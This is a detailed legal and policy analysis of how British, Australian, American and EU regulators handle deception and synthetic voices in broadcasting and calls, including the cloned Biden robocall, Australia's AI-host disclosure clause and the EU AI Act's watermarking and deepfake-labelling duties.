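Ofcom imposed its heaviest fines for deceiving viewers after a scandal over television phone-ins. Callers had paid premium rates to enter competitions that some of them had no chance of winning.

GMTV, which held ITV's breakfast television licence, hired Opera Telecom to run its competitions. In 2007 the BBC's *Panorama* alleged that Opera's staff had picked winners before the phone lines closed. An investigation found that this had happened from May 2003 to April 2007. Viewers sent in 62 million entries during that time, and up to 25 million of them might have qualified for refunds, according to *The Independent*.

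Ofcom fined GMTV £2 million that September and ordered it to broadcast the findings three times. Ofcom described the running of the competitions as "gross negligence", according to Out-Law, a legal news service. The fine equalled the previous record. It would have been higher if GMTV's managing director and head of competitions had not resigned and the company had not organised refunds, according to IRIS, a European legal newsletter. The regulator of premium-rate phone services separately fined Opera, the contractor that had picked the winners, £250,000.

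In December 2007 Ofcom fined Channel 4 £1.5 million over the *You Say, We Pay* and *Deal or No Deal* competitions. The following May it fined ITV £5.675 million, and ITV promised a further £7.8 million for compensation and charity. informitv's *ITV receives record fine for phoney competitions* (2008) reports that ITV told Ofcom no senior manager had overall responsibility for the integrity of its premium-rate services. The American owner of WHBI lost its licence renewal in the 1970s for a similar lack of control.

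Ofcom had more specific rules than Rule 2.2 for these cases. Ofcom (2008) found that LWT, an ITV company, had broken the rules on fair competitions and premium-rate phone lines in three competitions on *Ant & Dec's Saturday Night Takeaway*. According to IRIS, the rule against misleading viewers was also relevant to the ITV fine. Today's code has four rules on competitions and votes, one of which forbids broadcasters from materially misleading the audience about them.

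The phone-in deception was easy to prove material because viewers had spent money on it. Material deception is harder to show in factual programmes, where the audience usually suffers no measurable loss, but Ofcom has still fined broadcasters over them. According to its *Decision*, it fined the television channel Loveworld £25,000 for breaking rules 2.1, on generally accepted standards, and 2.2 in broadcasts in February 2021.

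### A deepfake of the Queen

At 3.25 pm on Christmas Day 2020, Channel 4 broadcast an alternative to the Queen's annual message. An AI-generated Queen joked about the royal family and the prime minister, and danced on a table. Channel 4 (2020) had announced the film beforehand as a warning about technology that helps spread misinformation.

Ofcom's *Weekly Broadcast Report* (2021) counted 347 complaints about Channel 4's deepfake of the Queen by 4 January, and the total later reached 354. According to BBC News' *Channel 4 Deepfake Queen complaints dropped by Ofcom*, Ofcom decided not to pursue them because Channel 4 had made clear that it manipulated the images deliberately, to make a point about trust in what people see online, and because audiences expected the satirical tone from Channel 4.

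The case gives little guidance on how Ofcom would treat a deepfake that fooled people, because the complaints were about decency and disrespect for the monarch. It does suggest that a broadcaster can use a deepfake of a real person without permission if the audience can tell it is a deepfake. Ofcom did not say how clear the disclosure had to be or how often it had to appear. Both of Ofcom's reasons also depended on people watching the film on Channel 4. Someone who saw a short clip elsewhere might have had neither the explanation nor any expectation of satire.

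### A narrator's father

On 17 February 2025 BBC2 showed *Gaza: How to Survive a Warzone*, a documentary that followed four children and several adults through the war. International journalists could not enter Gaza, so the film relied on local crews. It did not tell viewers that its 13-year-old narrator was the son of a deputy minister of agriculture in the Hamas-run administration. The BBC later removed the film from its streaming service.

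HOYO Films, the independent company that made the documentary, knew about the father before the broadcast and did not tell the BBC. Under rule 2.2, Ofcom asked whether leaving out this information made the programme misleading, and then whether the omission harmed the audience or could have (Wilkins, 2025, *BBC's Panorama documentary "Gaza"*).

Ofcom answered yes to both questions. Ofcom (2025) said that viewers had lacked information that "may have been highly relevant to their assessment of the narrator", and that this failure could have eroded the high level of trust that audiences place in a BBC factual programme. HOYO's silence did not excuse the BBC, which had editorial responsibility for what it broadcast. Ofcom thought the BBC should have given the producers more guidance and checked more rigorously.

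Loss of trust is a broad idea of harm, because any serious deception by a trusted broadcaster could cause it. If it is enough, a programme that fails the first question may rarely pass the second. The American hoax rule, by contrast, does not count even fright as harm.

Ofcom called the breach serious and ordered the BBC to broadcast a statement of Ofcom's findings. Ofcom's *Decision* (2025) sets the broadcast for 9 pm on BBC2 on 17 November, exactly nine months after the documentary aired in the same slot. Ofcom had let the BBC investigate first, as it usually does with complaints about the BBC. The reviews took until July to conclude that the programme had broken the BBC's editorial guidelines.

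The film contained no synthetic media, but Ofcom's reasoning would apply to a documentary that did. A synthetic voice reading an accurate script probably doesn't change how much viewers should trust the documentary. If the documentary presented the same voice as an eyewitness, viewers would surely want to know that no such person had spoken.

### Ofcom's note on synthetic media

Ofcom had already told broadcasters, on 3 April 2023, how its rules would apply to AI. Ofcom's *Synthetic media (including deepfakes) in broadcast programming* is a two-page note that defines synthetic media as video, images, text or voice that AI algorithms have generated in whole or in part. It adds no rules. Ofcom wrote that it was "confident" the existing code would protect audiences, and listed the parts most likely to matter:

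- Rules 2.1 to 2.3 deal with harm and offence, including material that misleads.
- Rule 5.1 requires due accuracy in news.
- Section Seven of the code protects people and organisations from unfair treatment in programmes.
- Section Eight protects people's privacy.

The last two sections protect people whose voices have been cloned. The American hoax rule does not cover damage to reputation, but in Britain the mayor could complain of unfair treatment even if no listener had acted on the fake order.

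Ofcom also asked broadcasters to consider whether their checks needed to change. It noted that journalists have difficulty authenticating footage they find online, and warned that audiences might be harmed if it was not clear that they were watching a deepfake. But it did not require a label or give examples of how to make a deepfake clear to audiences. Ofcom has since researched labels and watermarks, but has not made either a general duty for broadcasters.

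Ofcom's approach has the advantage of not depending on a definition of AI that new technology could make outdated. But a producer who wants to use a synthetic narrator can't find out from the code whether to tell the audience, and has to predict how Ofcom would judge the finished programme.

### A host called Thy

CADA, a radio station in western Sydney, had a four-hour weekday show called *Workdays with Thy*, which began at 11 am. Its host, Thy, was a synthetic voice that introduced hip hop tracks. ElevenLabs, whose software generated the voice, says that CADA's owner, ARN Media, based Thy on an employee who works in finance, and that the project was "built on consent".

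ARN did not tell listeners that the host was synthetic. This became public when the Australian Financial Review reported it in April 2025. Staff had been whispering about the show for some time, according to the trade site radioinfo. ARN had recently made people redundant, and employees feared that it would use more synthetic hosts to cut costs.

CADA had broken no rule. The radio code in force at the time did not mention synthetic voices, and the employee had agreed to lend the voice. The complaint was that listeners had spent four hours a day with a host they took for a person. Nobody suggested that the show had spread false information. Ofcom would probably have found nothing to investigate under rule 2.2, because a music show is not a factual programme and it is hard to see how it harmed listeners.

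### How the industry wrote the rule

Australia's system of industry codes is called co-regulation. The regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), can register a code only if it provides appropriate safeguards for the community, most providers in that part of the industry have endorsed it, and the public has had an adequate chance to comment. ACMA says nobody can enforce a code until it is registered.

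A registered code binds every licensee it covers, including any that opposed it. American stations could avoid the NAB's codes by not subscribing.

Commercial Radio & Audio, the industry body, was already reviewing its 2017 code when the Thy story broke. In its *Code Review*, it proposed only some modernised wording and firmer duties to correct errors, and judged that the code was otherwise working well. The document included questions for the public about decency, news, Australian music and complaints, but did not mention synthetic presenters.

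ACMA had not raised them either. It mentioned generative AI in its list of concerns, but only because stations might repeat false material from social media. It suggested that the code commit stations to taking special care when checking such sources.

The AI clause seems to have entered the code after the consultation closed on 18 May 2025, so the public probably never commented on its wording. ACMA registered the code on 10 February 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. ACMA's *AI disclosure required under new commercial radio rules* describes the code as the first in Australian broadcasting to address AI. ACMA's chair, Nerida O'Loughlin, said listeners wanted to know when stations were using AI.

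ACMA can refuse to register a code it thinks is too weak. In 2025 it declined to register a new code for commercial television, mainly because of the code's rules on alcohol advertising (ACMA, 2025). A refusal leaves the old code in force, which in that case dated from 2015. If ACMA had rejected the radio code because its AI clause was too narrow, stations would have had no AI clause at all for a while.

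### What clause 11 requires

The duty is in clause 11 of Commercial Radio & Audio's *Commercial Radio Code of Practice* (2026), under the heading "AI transparency". It applies when a station broadcasts a regularly scheduled programme or a news programme "hosted by a synthetic voice generated by artificial intelligence". The licensee then "will provide appropriate transparency of such fact" in at least one of three ways:

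- "during the episode or a later episode" of the programme;
- on the website or social media channels of the programme, station or licensee, as appropriate;
- "in any other way that the Licensee considers is appropriate in all the circumstances".

The code defines a regularly scheduled programme as one that the station schedules at least once a month. A news programme can be a single bulletin or news flash. The duty "does not apply in relation to any other content" in the programme, and the code gives weather, traffic, music and advertisements as examples.

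The clause would clearly cover *Workdays with Thy*. ARN could comply with a sentence on CADA's website, which a listener in a car might never see, or with an announcement in a later episode, which would not help somebody who heard only the first. Either notice would fall far short of the American rule of 1928, which required an announcement before every record.

Lee (2026), in *ACMA updates commercial radio code with AI disclosure, kids-hours and music debate*, wrote that stations must "clearly inform audiences". The clause calls for "appropriate" transparency and does not contain the word "clearly". Under its third option, the licensee decides what is appropriate.

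The clause also leaves out much of what worries people about synthetic voices, such as a cloned politician in a news report, a synthetic caller on a talk show or a one-off special with a synthetic host. It treats an invented voice the same as an imitation of a famous presenter. The code does not define "hosted", so it is unclear whether the clause applies when a human and a synthetic voice share a show.

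The clause covers only commercial radio. The ABC and SBS, Australia's national broadcasters, write their own codes, which do not need ACMA's approval, according to ACMA's *Broadcasting industry codes of practice*. Commercial television still has its 2015 code. The clause does not cover online streams either, even of the same programme, because ACMA's powers over codes do not extend to the internet. That gap is growing, as 31% of Australians aged 25 to 54 listened to radio online in a given week in 2024, up from 15% in 2021. O'Loughlin has asked stations to apply the code voluntarily to their on-demand streaming and warned that new regulations may follow if they don't.

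### "Not close to good enough"

Simon Kennedy, president of the Australian Association of Voice Actors, called the disclosure rules a step forward but "not close to good enough". Kennedy told the news agency AAP that companies were increasingly using AI voices commercially, and that people should know whenever they are not listening to a human. Kennedy wants a law to that effect. Dudley-Nicholson notes in *Artificial announcers to be outed in radio rule refresh* that the government's National AI Plan, published in December 2025, proposed no law specific to AI.

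Voice actors have a financial interest in labelling, because a notice on every synthetic voice would make human voices look better. The musicians' union had a similar interest when the American commission made stations disclose that they were playing records. That does not make the voice actors' objection wrong. Advertisements are an important part of their work, and a synthetic voice in an advertisement is trying to persuade people to buy something. The Australian code requires stations to make advertisements recognisable as advertisements, but not to reveal that a satisfied customer's voice in one is synthetic.

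There is a reasonable case for exempting traffic and weather reports. They are short and frequent, and a notice on each would soon become as tiresome as the announcement "This is a phonograph record". Listeners also care more about whether a traffic report is right than about who reads it. These reasons don't justify exempting advertisements, which could carry a short notice in the recording itself, and they don't explain why a station may put the notice for a daily host on a website.

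The rule is probably narrow partly because the industry drafted it. Most commercial stations had to endorse a rule that would restrict them, and a notice about hosts is a small burden. Commercial Radio & Audio's chief executive, Lizzie Young, presented the code as a sign that the industry was leading the way.

### Complaints since July

No complaint or finding under clause 11 seems to have become public in the code's first five months, but the procedure is slow. A listener has to complain to the station first and can go to ACMA only if the reply is unsatisfactory or never comes. Stations report code complaints every quarter to Commercial Radio & Audio, which publishes a national summary once a year, so a complaint from July may not appear until 2027.

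The bigger problem is detecting synthetic hosts. ACMA says it monitors compliance with the code mainly through complaints, but a listener who takes a synthetic host for a human has no reason to complain. ARN's staff knew about Thy, and a newspaper made the story public. Future cases may well come to light the same way, through employees or suppliers. If a case reaches ACMA, the facts should be easy to establish, because the station must know whether it employs its presenter.

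A station does not breach the code through a reasonable mistake or "reasonable reliance on information supplied by another person". If a syndicator assures a station that the host of a bought-in show is human, the station probably has a defence. The BBC had no such defence in the Gaza case, but HOYO had kept quiet rather than given a false assurance. An Australian station that never asked would find it harder to show that it had relied on anything.

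A first breach would be unlikely to bring a heavy penalty. ACMA can add conditions to a station's licence after breaches of a code, as it did with the company behind *The Kyle and Jackie O Show*, an ARN breakfast programme. In March 2025, ACMA found that sexually explicit segments broke the decency rule, and further investigations followed. ACMA's *Statement of Reasons* (2026), which explains the extra condition, came out about a year after that finding. ACMA would presumably act even more slowly over a missing notice about a disc jockey's voice.

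The industry has no published plan to change the clause. Commercial Radio & Audio's *Regulation & Codes* lists one amendment for January 2027, which would remove the rules on gambling advertisements because a statute will replace them.

### Misled or merely synthetic

Ofcom's test is whether the audience was misled in a way that matters, while the test in Clause 11 is whether a synthetic voice was the host. These tests often give opposite results. The table applies both to some real and invented broadcasts, assuming each aired on a station the rule covers.

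| Broadcast | Ofcom's rules | Clause 11 |
|---|---|---|
| A synthetic voice hosts a daily music show, with no notice | Probably no breach | Breach |
| A synthetic voice reads accurate news bulletins, with no notice | Probably no breach | Breach |
| A human newsreader plays a cloned mayor's false evacuation order | Probably a breach of rule 5.1 | Does not apply |
| A deepfake hosts a yearly satirical special | No breach if the audience can tell | Does not apply |
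| A human narrator's relevant family tie goes unmentioned | Breach of rule 2.2 | Does not apply |

Other parts of the Australian code bar stations from simulating news or events in a way that is likely to mislead or alarm, unless they do so reasonably and in good faith for a purpose such as satire. Stations must also make reasonable efforts to present news accurately. A newsroom that aired the mayor's cloned voice would therefore have to explain itself, but it could cite time pressure and reasonable mistake, both of which the code allows for.

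Clause 11 is easier to obey than rule 2.2. A station knows the clause applies as soon as it decides to use a synthetic host, just as a producer can know that a trailer contains alert tones. Under rule 2.2, the BBC had to learn about the narrator's family and then judge how much that would matter to viewers.

However, a station can design its programmes to avoid a clear disclosure trigger. For example, a human could greet listeners at the top of each hour and a synthetic voice could introduce the songs. Whether that programme is "hosted by a synthetic voice" will remain unclear until somebody complains and ACMA decides.

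## The cloned Biden call and the FCC's proposal on AI in political advertisements

The British and Australian codes deal with what stations air, but in the FCC's first big case of a cloned voice, the voice reached voters over the telephone network, which the FCC also regulates. A few months later, the FCC proposed a rule for broadcasters on AI in political advertisements.

### A Sunday evening in New Hampshire

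On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of people in the state received calls from a voice that sounded like President Biden's. It told Democrats to "save your vote for the November election", although voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in November.

The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) reconstructs the preparations from emails, text messages and an interview with the organiser, political consultant Steve Kramer. On the Friday, Kramer ordered a robocall (an automated call that plays a recording) from Voice Broadcasting for Sunday night. At 8.57 am on Saturday, he emailed a script to a street magician he knew. The magician used software from ElevenLabs, which also generated the Australian host Thy, and sent back two versions of the recording at 10.13. Kramer's father paid $150 for the work.

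Kramer also chose the number that would appear on caller ID, which belonged to the household of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party who was running a write-in campaign for Biden. Kramer said people are more likely to answer a local number. Voice Broadcasting added a line telling people to ring that number if they wanted no more calls. By 7.12 pm it had placed 9,581 calls, and the former chair, who knew nothing about them, spent dinner answering calls from strangers.

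Kramer told the magician that nobody could trace the calls, because the number was false. But phone companies keep records of who hands them each call, and an industry group uses those records to trace calls back from one company to the next. It needed nothing from the recording itself to trace these calls to Lingo Telecom, which had put many of them onto the public network. Lingo named its customer, Life Corporation. Life named Voice Broadcasting, which has the same owners, and Voice Broadcasting's client, Kramer. By 6 February the authorities had sent Lingo and Life letters demanding that they stop.

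The magician went public on 23 February. Kramer admitted responsibility three days later and said he had meant the calls to bring about regulation of AI.

### A fine for the false number

On 8 February the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. That law forbids calling a home with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed or an exemption applies. The ruling meant that a caller could not argue that a lifelike clone falls outside the law because it sounds human. The law already covered Kramer's message because it was a recording, so the ruling matters more for software that talks to people live.

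The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 under a different law, the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which makes it illegal to display a misleading number with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The offence does not depend on what the caller says, although the FCC treated the cloned voice as evidence that Kramer meant to deceive. If Kramer had displayed his own number, this law would not have applied, however convincing the cloned voice was.

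The FCC had to prove intent, which it never needs to do when a station plays emergency alert tones. It did not have to prove that anyone believed the message or stayed home, whereas the 1992 hoax rule requires actual harm. It set the fine at $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls it had verified, then doubled the total because the conduct was so serious.

Kramer never answered the FCC's notice. Insurance Journal (2025) reported in December that he was refusing to pay the fine. The Department of Justice would have to sue to collect it, as with any FCC fine.

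### Acquitted by a jury, liable by default

New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer in May 2024 with more than two dozen counts of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, according to Fortune (2024). At the trial Kramer admitted arranging the calls and described them as "my one good deed this year". He argued that the suppression law did not apply because the primary was only a straw poll after the national Democratic Party took away New Hampshire's early place in the calendar. In June 2025 the jury acquitted him on all counts, as New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reported. Since Kramer had admitted the facts, the jury probably based its verdict on that legal argument or on his motives, but jurors do not give reasons.

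The League of Women Voters and three voters who had received the call brought a civil suit. Lingo, Life and Voice Broadcasting settled. Kramer never appeared, so the court took the allegations as true. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) found him liable on four counts, under the Voting Rights Act, the robocall statute and two state laws. One state law is a telephone version of sponsorship identification, requiring a recorded political message to identify who is sending it and who is paying for it. The other forbids misrepresenting where a political call comes from.

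The report set each voter's damages at $500 under the robocall statute and $2,000 under the state laws, then tripled the sum to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly. All three voters had realised the caller was not Biden, and all had voted. Kramer's acquittal did not help him because the civil claims came under different laws and needed less proof. In November 2025 the court entered judgment and barred him from running similar schemes anywhere in the country. He said he would not pay the voters either.

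The judgment's weight as a precedent is doubtful, although the League of Women Voters called it a "critical precedent". Nobody argued Kramer's side, and the report assumed, without deciding, that private parties can sue under the relevant part of the Voting Rights Act, a point on which other courts disagree.

### How a phone company vouches for a caller

Lingo's part in the affair is the most useful for anyone designing a provenance rule. Since June 2021 American phone companies have had to attach a signed statement about the caller to calls on their internet-based networks. The industry calls the system STIR/SHAKEN, and it works like this:

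1. A customer's call reaches the first phone company in the chain, with a number to display.
2. That company decides how well it knows the caller and picks one of three levels, A, B or C.
3. It writes the level into a header that travels with the call, and signs the header cryptographically with a certificate that proves which company is signing.
4. Other companies along the route pass the header on.
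5. The recipient's phone company checks the signature. It uses the level, along with other information, to decide whether to block the call or flag it as suspicious.

Level A means the signing company put the call on the network, can identify its customer, and has verified the customer's right to use the number. At level B, it knows the customer but has not verified their right to use the number. At level C, it has no relationship with the caller, as when a call arrives from abroad. The levels cover only the caller and the number, so a correctly signed call can still carry a cloned voice.

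Lingo signed 3,978 of the New Hampshire calls at level A. It knew Life, a customer for 16 years, but it had not assigned the number and had no evidence that Life or Life's clients were entitled to use it. The highest level it could properly claim was therefore B.

Lingo first told the FCC that a switch had applied the A "inadvertently". It later said that its policy was to rely on a one-page form from July 2021, in which Life had ticked a box promising to identify its own customers and check their numbers. Shortly before the FCC announced the case, Lingo raised its count of wrongly signed calls to 13,235, more than the 9,581 calls Life had reported in total. The FCC had no time to check the new figure. It proposed a fine of $2 million, or $1,000 for each of 2,000 calls that it had verified.

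In the FCC's view, the form left all the checking to the customer. The foreign-sponsorship rules require less of stations, which only have to ask the buyer and may accept the answer. The difference seems fair, because a company that signs at level A is stating that it has verified the number itself, while a station is passing on what it was told. Lingo had also asked Life only once, two and a half years earlier, about every call Life would ever send.

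Still, nobody had told phone companies how much checking was enough. The technical standard lists a "business agreement" among the ways to establish that a customer may use a number, and Lingo could claim to have one. In *Statement of Commissioner Nathan Simington*, Simington (2024) concluded that Lingo "probably complied with industry standards" and that the FCC was using a fine to create a stricter standard. He voted for the notice anyway but wanted a proper rule to follow immediately. In a separate statement, Brendan Carr also warned against making rules through enforcement.

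Lingo settled in August 2024 for $1 million, payable in four instalments. The consent decree, attached to the FCC's *Order* (2024), replaces the vague standard with a rule that Lingo may sign at level A only if it supplied the number itself. Lingo must also collect documents showing that each business customer on the type of line Life used exists, has a physical address and does the work it claims to do. It may not accept cryptocurrency, gift cards or cash for carrying calls. The decree runs for three years, and the FCC can add a year for each breach.

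Eight months later, a group of state attorneys general wrote to Lingo alleging that it was still carrying large volumes of suspicious robocalls. The State AG Task Force (2025) cited a sample of 120 calls, all of which Lingo had signed at level C. If the allegation is right, Lingo was still carrying these callers' calls even though it no longer vouched for them. An honest signature gives the next company a reason to be suspicious, but it doesn't stop the call unless someone acts on it.

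### A question for every political advertiser

In July 2024 the FCC voted three to two to propose a rule on AI in political advertisements (MB Docket 24-211). The rule would have covered radio and television stations, and cable and satellite companies for the programming they control, but not phone calls like Kramer's.

Under the proposal published in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, a station agreeing to sell airtime for a political advertisement would have to tell the buyer about the rule and ask whether the advertisement contained AI-generated content. If the buyer said yes, the station would have to make an announcement just before or during the advertisement. On radio, a clear voice would have to say: "The following message contains information generated in whole or in part by artificial intelligence." A television station could instead show similar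 words on screen for at least four seconds. The station would also have to put a notice in its online political file, a public record of who has bought political airtime.

The proposed duty to ask about AI content closely follows the diligence stations already owe in identifying sponsors. The fixed wording resembles "This is a phonograph record" and would have taken about five seconds of a radio spot. Candidates' advertisements must already state that the candidate approved them.

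The FCC's proposed definition of AI-generated content would cover any picture, sound or video made with "computational technology or other machine-based system" that shows how a person looks, speaks or behaves, or that shows an event or situation. It expressly includes synthetic voices that sound human. It would apply whether or not the content is false or anyone would mistake it for real. Read literally, it might even include ordinary computer animation that depicts an event.

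This breadth drew one of the main objections. A purely instrumental jingle would probably fall outside the definition, because it depicts nobody and nothing, but a jingle sung by a synthetic voice would need the same announcement as a fake recording of an opponent confessing to a crime. The FCC also expected candidates to use AI to speak to voters in several languages and small campaigns to use it to save money, and these advertisements would need the label too.

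The FCC replied that it was not banning or restricting anything, and that listeners could judge each advertisement for themselves. It also called the definition easy to apply. That is an advantage, since a narrower rule about deceptive content would make a station's sales staff decide which political advertisements are deceptive. But a warning that precedes harmless advertisements as often as dangerous ones does little to help listeners judge them.

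Carr and Simington, who had both supported the action against Lingo, voted against this proposal. Carr argued that the FCC lacked the authority because Congress had given responsibility for campaign advertising to the Federal Election Commission, which was then considering a petition on deceptive AI in campaigns. The majority replied that the petition concerned only fraudulent misrepresentation by federal candidates and their agents, while its rule would also cover state candidates and advertisements about issues. It based its authority mainly on its general power to make rules in the public interest, which it had used before to regulate contests. It was less sure of its authority over cable companies, conceding that this power does not extend to them.

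Carr also objected that the same advertisement would carry a government-ordered warning on television but not on a streaming service. The FCC has no comparable authority over online advertising, so it could not require the warning there. It argued that a federal rule would at least treat all stations alike, since state laws differed and some exempted broadcasters. A viewer who sees labels on television might still wrongly assume that an unlabelled video online is genuine.

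The compelled-speech objection is that the government would be writing words for stations to speak over political messages, which the First Amendment protects most strongly. The FCC answered that courts see requiring disclosure as milder than restricting speech, and that asking a question and reading a sentence aloud is a modest burden. Another argument for disclosure is that federal law forbids stations to censor candidates' advertisements, so a station that receives a candidate's deepfake cannot cut the fake part, and a label is one of the few things it could add.

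In its proposal, the FCC asked what a station should do if the buyer never replied, or if a credible outsider reported that an advertisement contained AI after the buyer had denied it. It also asked how a station could label an advertisement that arrives inside a network programme from an advertiser it has never dealt with. Comments closed in September 2024, too late for a rule to take effect before that November's election.

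No final rule seems to have followed. Carr became the FCC's chairman in January 2025, and by that December the agency had shown signs of loosening regulation, according to Insurance Journal. Unless it revives the proposal, no FCC rule will require stations to ask political advertisers about AI. That leaves the matter to the states, whose laws face their own difficulties. In September 2026, a federal judge ruled that Montana could not enforce its AI labelling law against a former state lawmaker and his political committee, according to O'Neil (2026), *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit*.

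## Marking and labelling duties on AI developers and users

The FCC's proposal on political advertisements would have covered AI-generated voices only through the stations that aired them. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, instead places duties on the companies that make AI tools and on the people who use them at work. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026.

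Article 50 also covers chatbots and emotion recognition systems, but two of its duties matter most for synthetic audio. The provider that develops a system must mark the system's output so that software can detect that it is synthetic, and the deployer that uses the system must tell the audience when a recording is a deepfake.

### Who has a duty

The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains these roles. A provider can be based anywhere, as long as people in the EU use the system or its output. It must mark synthetic audio whether or not the audio imitates anyone, so a synthetic voice reading a shopping list needs a mark. Tools that only help with standard editing are exempt. This exemption would presumably cover software that removes hiss from a genuine interview, but not software that changes the speaker's words.

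A company that uses AI is the deployer for everything its employees do under its instructions, and it remains the deployer when it uses freelancers under its control. The FCC similarly considers a licensee responsible for what its staff do.

People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers, even if they post a deepfake on social media. So someone who clones the mayor's voice at home, fakes an evacuation order and uploads it has no duty under Article 50 to label it. The exemption ends if the person regularly makes money from the activity or does it as part of a job. Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the fake Biden calls, would probably have counted as a deployer. If he had sent the calls to voters in an EU country after August 2026, he would have had to disclose that the voice was artificial. A regulator could have fined him for not doing so, without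 proving that he meant to deceive anyone or that the calls kept anyone from voting.

### What counts as a deepfake

Under the AI Act, a deepfake is a picture, video or sound recording that AI has generated or altered, that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events", and that someone would wrongly take to be genuine. The European Commission divides this definition into three tests. The content must closely resemble its subject, the subject must be "existing", and a person must be likely to mistake the content for the real thing.

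The Commission reads "existing" broadly to include people and events that could plausibly exist, so a deepfake need not imitate anyone in particular. On this reading, Thy, the synthetic host of an Australian music show, would probably have been a deepfake in Europe, because listeners took the voice for a real presenter's. A synthetic "satisfied customer" in an advertisement would probably be one too, although Australia's radio code exempts advertisements. This matters to advertisers, who have used AI voice-overs and testimonials for some time, according to Gleiss Lutz, a German law firm. A court might not accept the Commission's reading, because it goes well beyond the ordinary meaning of "existing".

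The third test depends on the audience, so a deployer may consider who is likely to hear the recording, in what setting, and what they expect. If listeners know that a station's traffic reports are synthetic, the voice may not mislead them. Ofcom asks a similar question, but under its rule 2.2 the deception must also be capable of causing harm or offence, which Article 50 does not require.

### An editor can exempt text but not a recording

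Deployers must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer must know the subject and check the substance, not just the spelling, and an editor must have the power to change or reject the text.

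*European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) explains that broadcasters and newspapers can use their existing editorial procedures to qualify. Other organisations need a written policy that identifies who is responsible.

Audio has no equivalent exemption. If a newsroom uses AI to draft a report about a dam and an editor checks every fact, it can publish the report on its website without a label. If a clone of its newsreader's voice then reads the same report on air, the newsroom will probably have to disclose that the voice is artificial, even though the newsreader agreed and the report is accurate. The distinction makes some sense, because an editor can vouch for the facts in a text, but checking facts doesn't correct a listener's mistaken belief that a person is speaking.

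### A voluntary code under a compulsory law

Article 50 requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, but does not explain how to make them. The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 June.

Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission says that it and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code an adequate way to show compliance. Signing is not conclusive proof that a company obeys the law. A company that doesn't sign has to show that its own methods are good enough, and can expect more requests for information. A company that ignores the code is still bound by Article 50, whereas a station that left the American broadcasters' code of the 1950s no longer had to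 meet that code's standards.

The Commission has also written guidelines on who and what Article 50 covers. On 20 July, less than two weeks before the duties began, it approved only their content. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), formal adoption had to wait for translations, and the guidelines would apply only once adopted. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a page last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages.

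Three dates matter for companies:

- On 2 August 2026, Article 50 began to apply. Deployers had to start disclosing deepfakes, and providers had to mark the output of any system that they put on the market from that day.
- On 2 December 2026, the marking duty reached systems that were already on the market in August. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, had given their providers four extra months, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains.
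- By 2 February 2027, providers that signed the code must have made it easier to check a file for different companies' watermarks. This date comes from the code, not the Act.

Deployers do not have to go back and label deepfakes that they generated before August 2026.

### Two marks in every file

The code's drafters concluded that no single technique yet meets all four of the Act's requirements. Signatories must therefore put two marks in most audio, image and video files.

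One method is signed metadata, here a time-stamped record that AI generated or altered the content. Common standards already exist, so anyone with the right software can read it. But the record is stored separately from the sound in the file, so a program that converts or re-saves the file may drop it.

The other mark is a watermark. It should remain in a copy that has lost its metadata, but finding it usually takes a detector from the company that made the watermark. Signatories must test whether their marks survive compression, changes of pitch and speed, and re-recording with a microphone held to a loudspeaker. The duty applies only as far as is technically feasible. Researchers have tested how well current watermarks survive alteration.

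A provider may also keep a fingerprint of each file its system generates, meaning a short description that it can look up later. Fingerprints cannot replace the two marks, but a future technique could if a provider proves that it works at least as well.

The code normally requires a provider to keep its signing key secret, but excuses it where this is impossible because people run the model on their own computers and every user has a copy of the key. Metadata signed with such a key is presumably weaker evidence, because a user who extracts the key could sign anything.

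### Free detectors

A mark is useful only if somebody can read it, so signatories must also provide a way to detect their marks. If the public might hear a system's output, they must have free access to the detector. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests if the detector is expensive to run. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups never have to pay.

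The detector must report whether it found metadata or a watermark. It must normally delete an uploaded file right after the check, which should reassure a journalist checking a leaked recording. The user can download a signed result showing which file the detector checked and when. A newsroom that received the mayor's evacuation order could keep the result as evidence that it had tried to verify the recording.

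The difficulty is knowing which detector to use. A journalist with a suspicious recording does not know whose software made it, if any, and may have to try one company's detector after another. This is the problem that signatories have to address by 2 February 2027. The code offers them several solutions:

- They can use a common way of sending queries, so that one program can consult many detectors.
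- They can add a "signpost" to each file, an openly readable mark that identifies the right detector.
- They can run a shared detector that any other signatory may join.
- They can use another method that works about as well.

Even a shared detector will find only the marks of participating companies. If it finds nothing, the recording may be genuine or may come from software that adds no mark.

### The ban on removing marks

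The code restricts the removal of marks in three ways, all of which bind the provider:

1. If a user uploads a file that already has metadata marks, the provider must make its best efforts to keep them in the output.
2. The provider must forbid users, in its terms or documentation, to remove or tamper with metadata marks intentionally. For open-source systems, it only has to describe this as good practice in the documentation.
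3. The provider must not sell or promote tools whose purpose is to defeat the marks.

None of this binds the stranger who trims the mayor's recording and passes it on, unless they have accepted the toolmaker's terms. The code only encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata in uploaded files.

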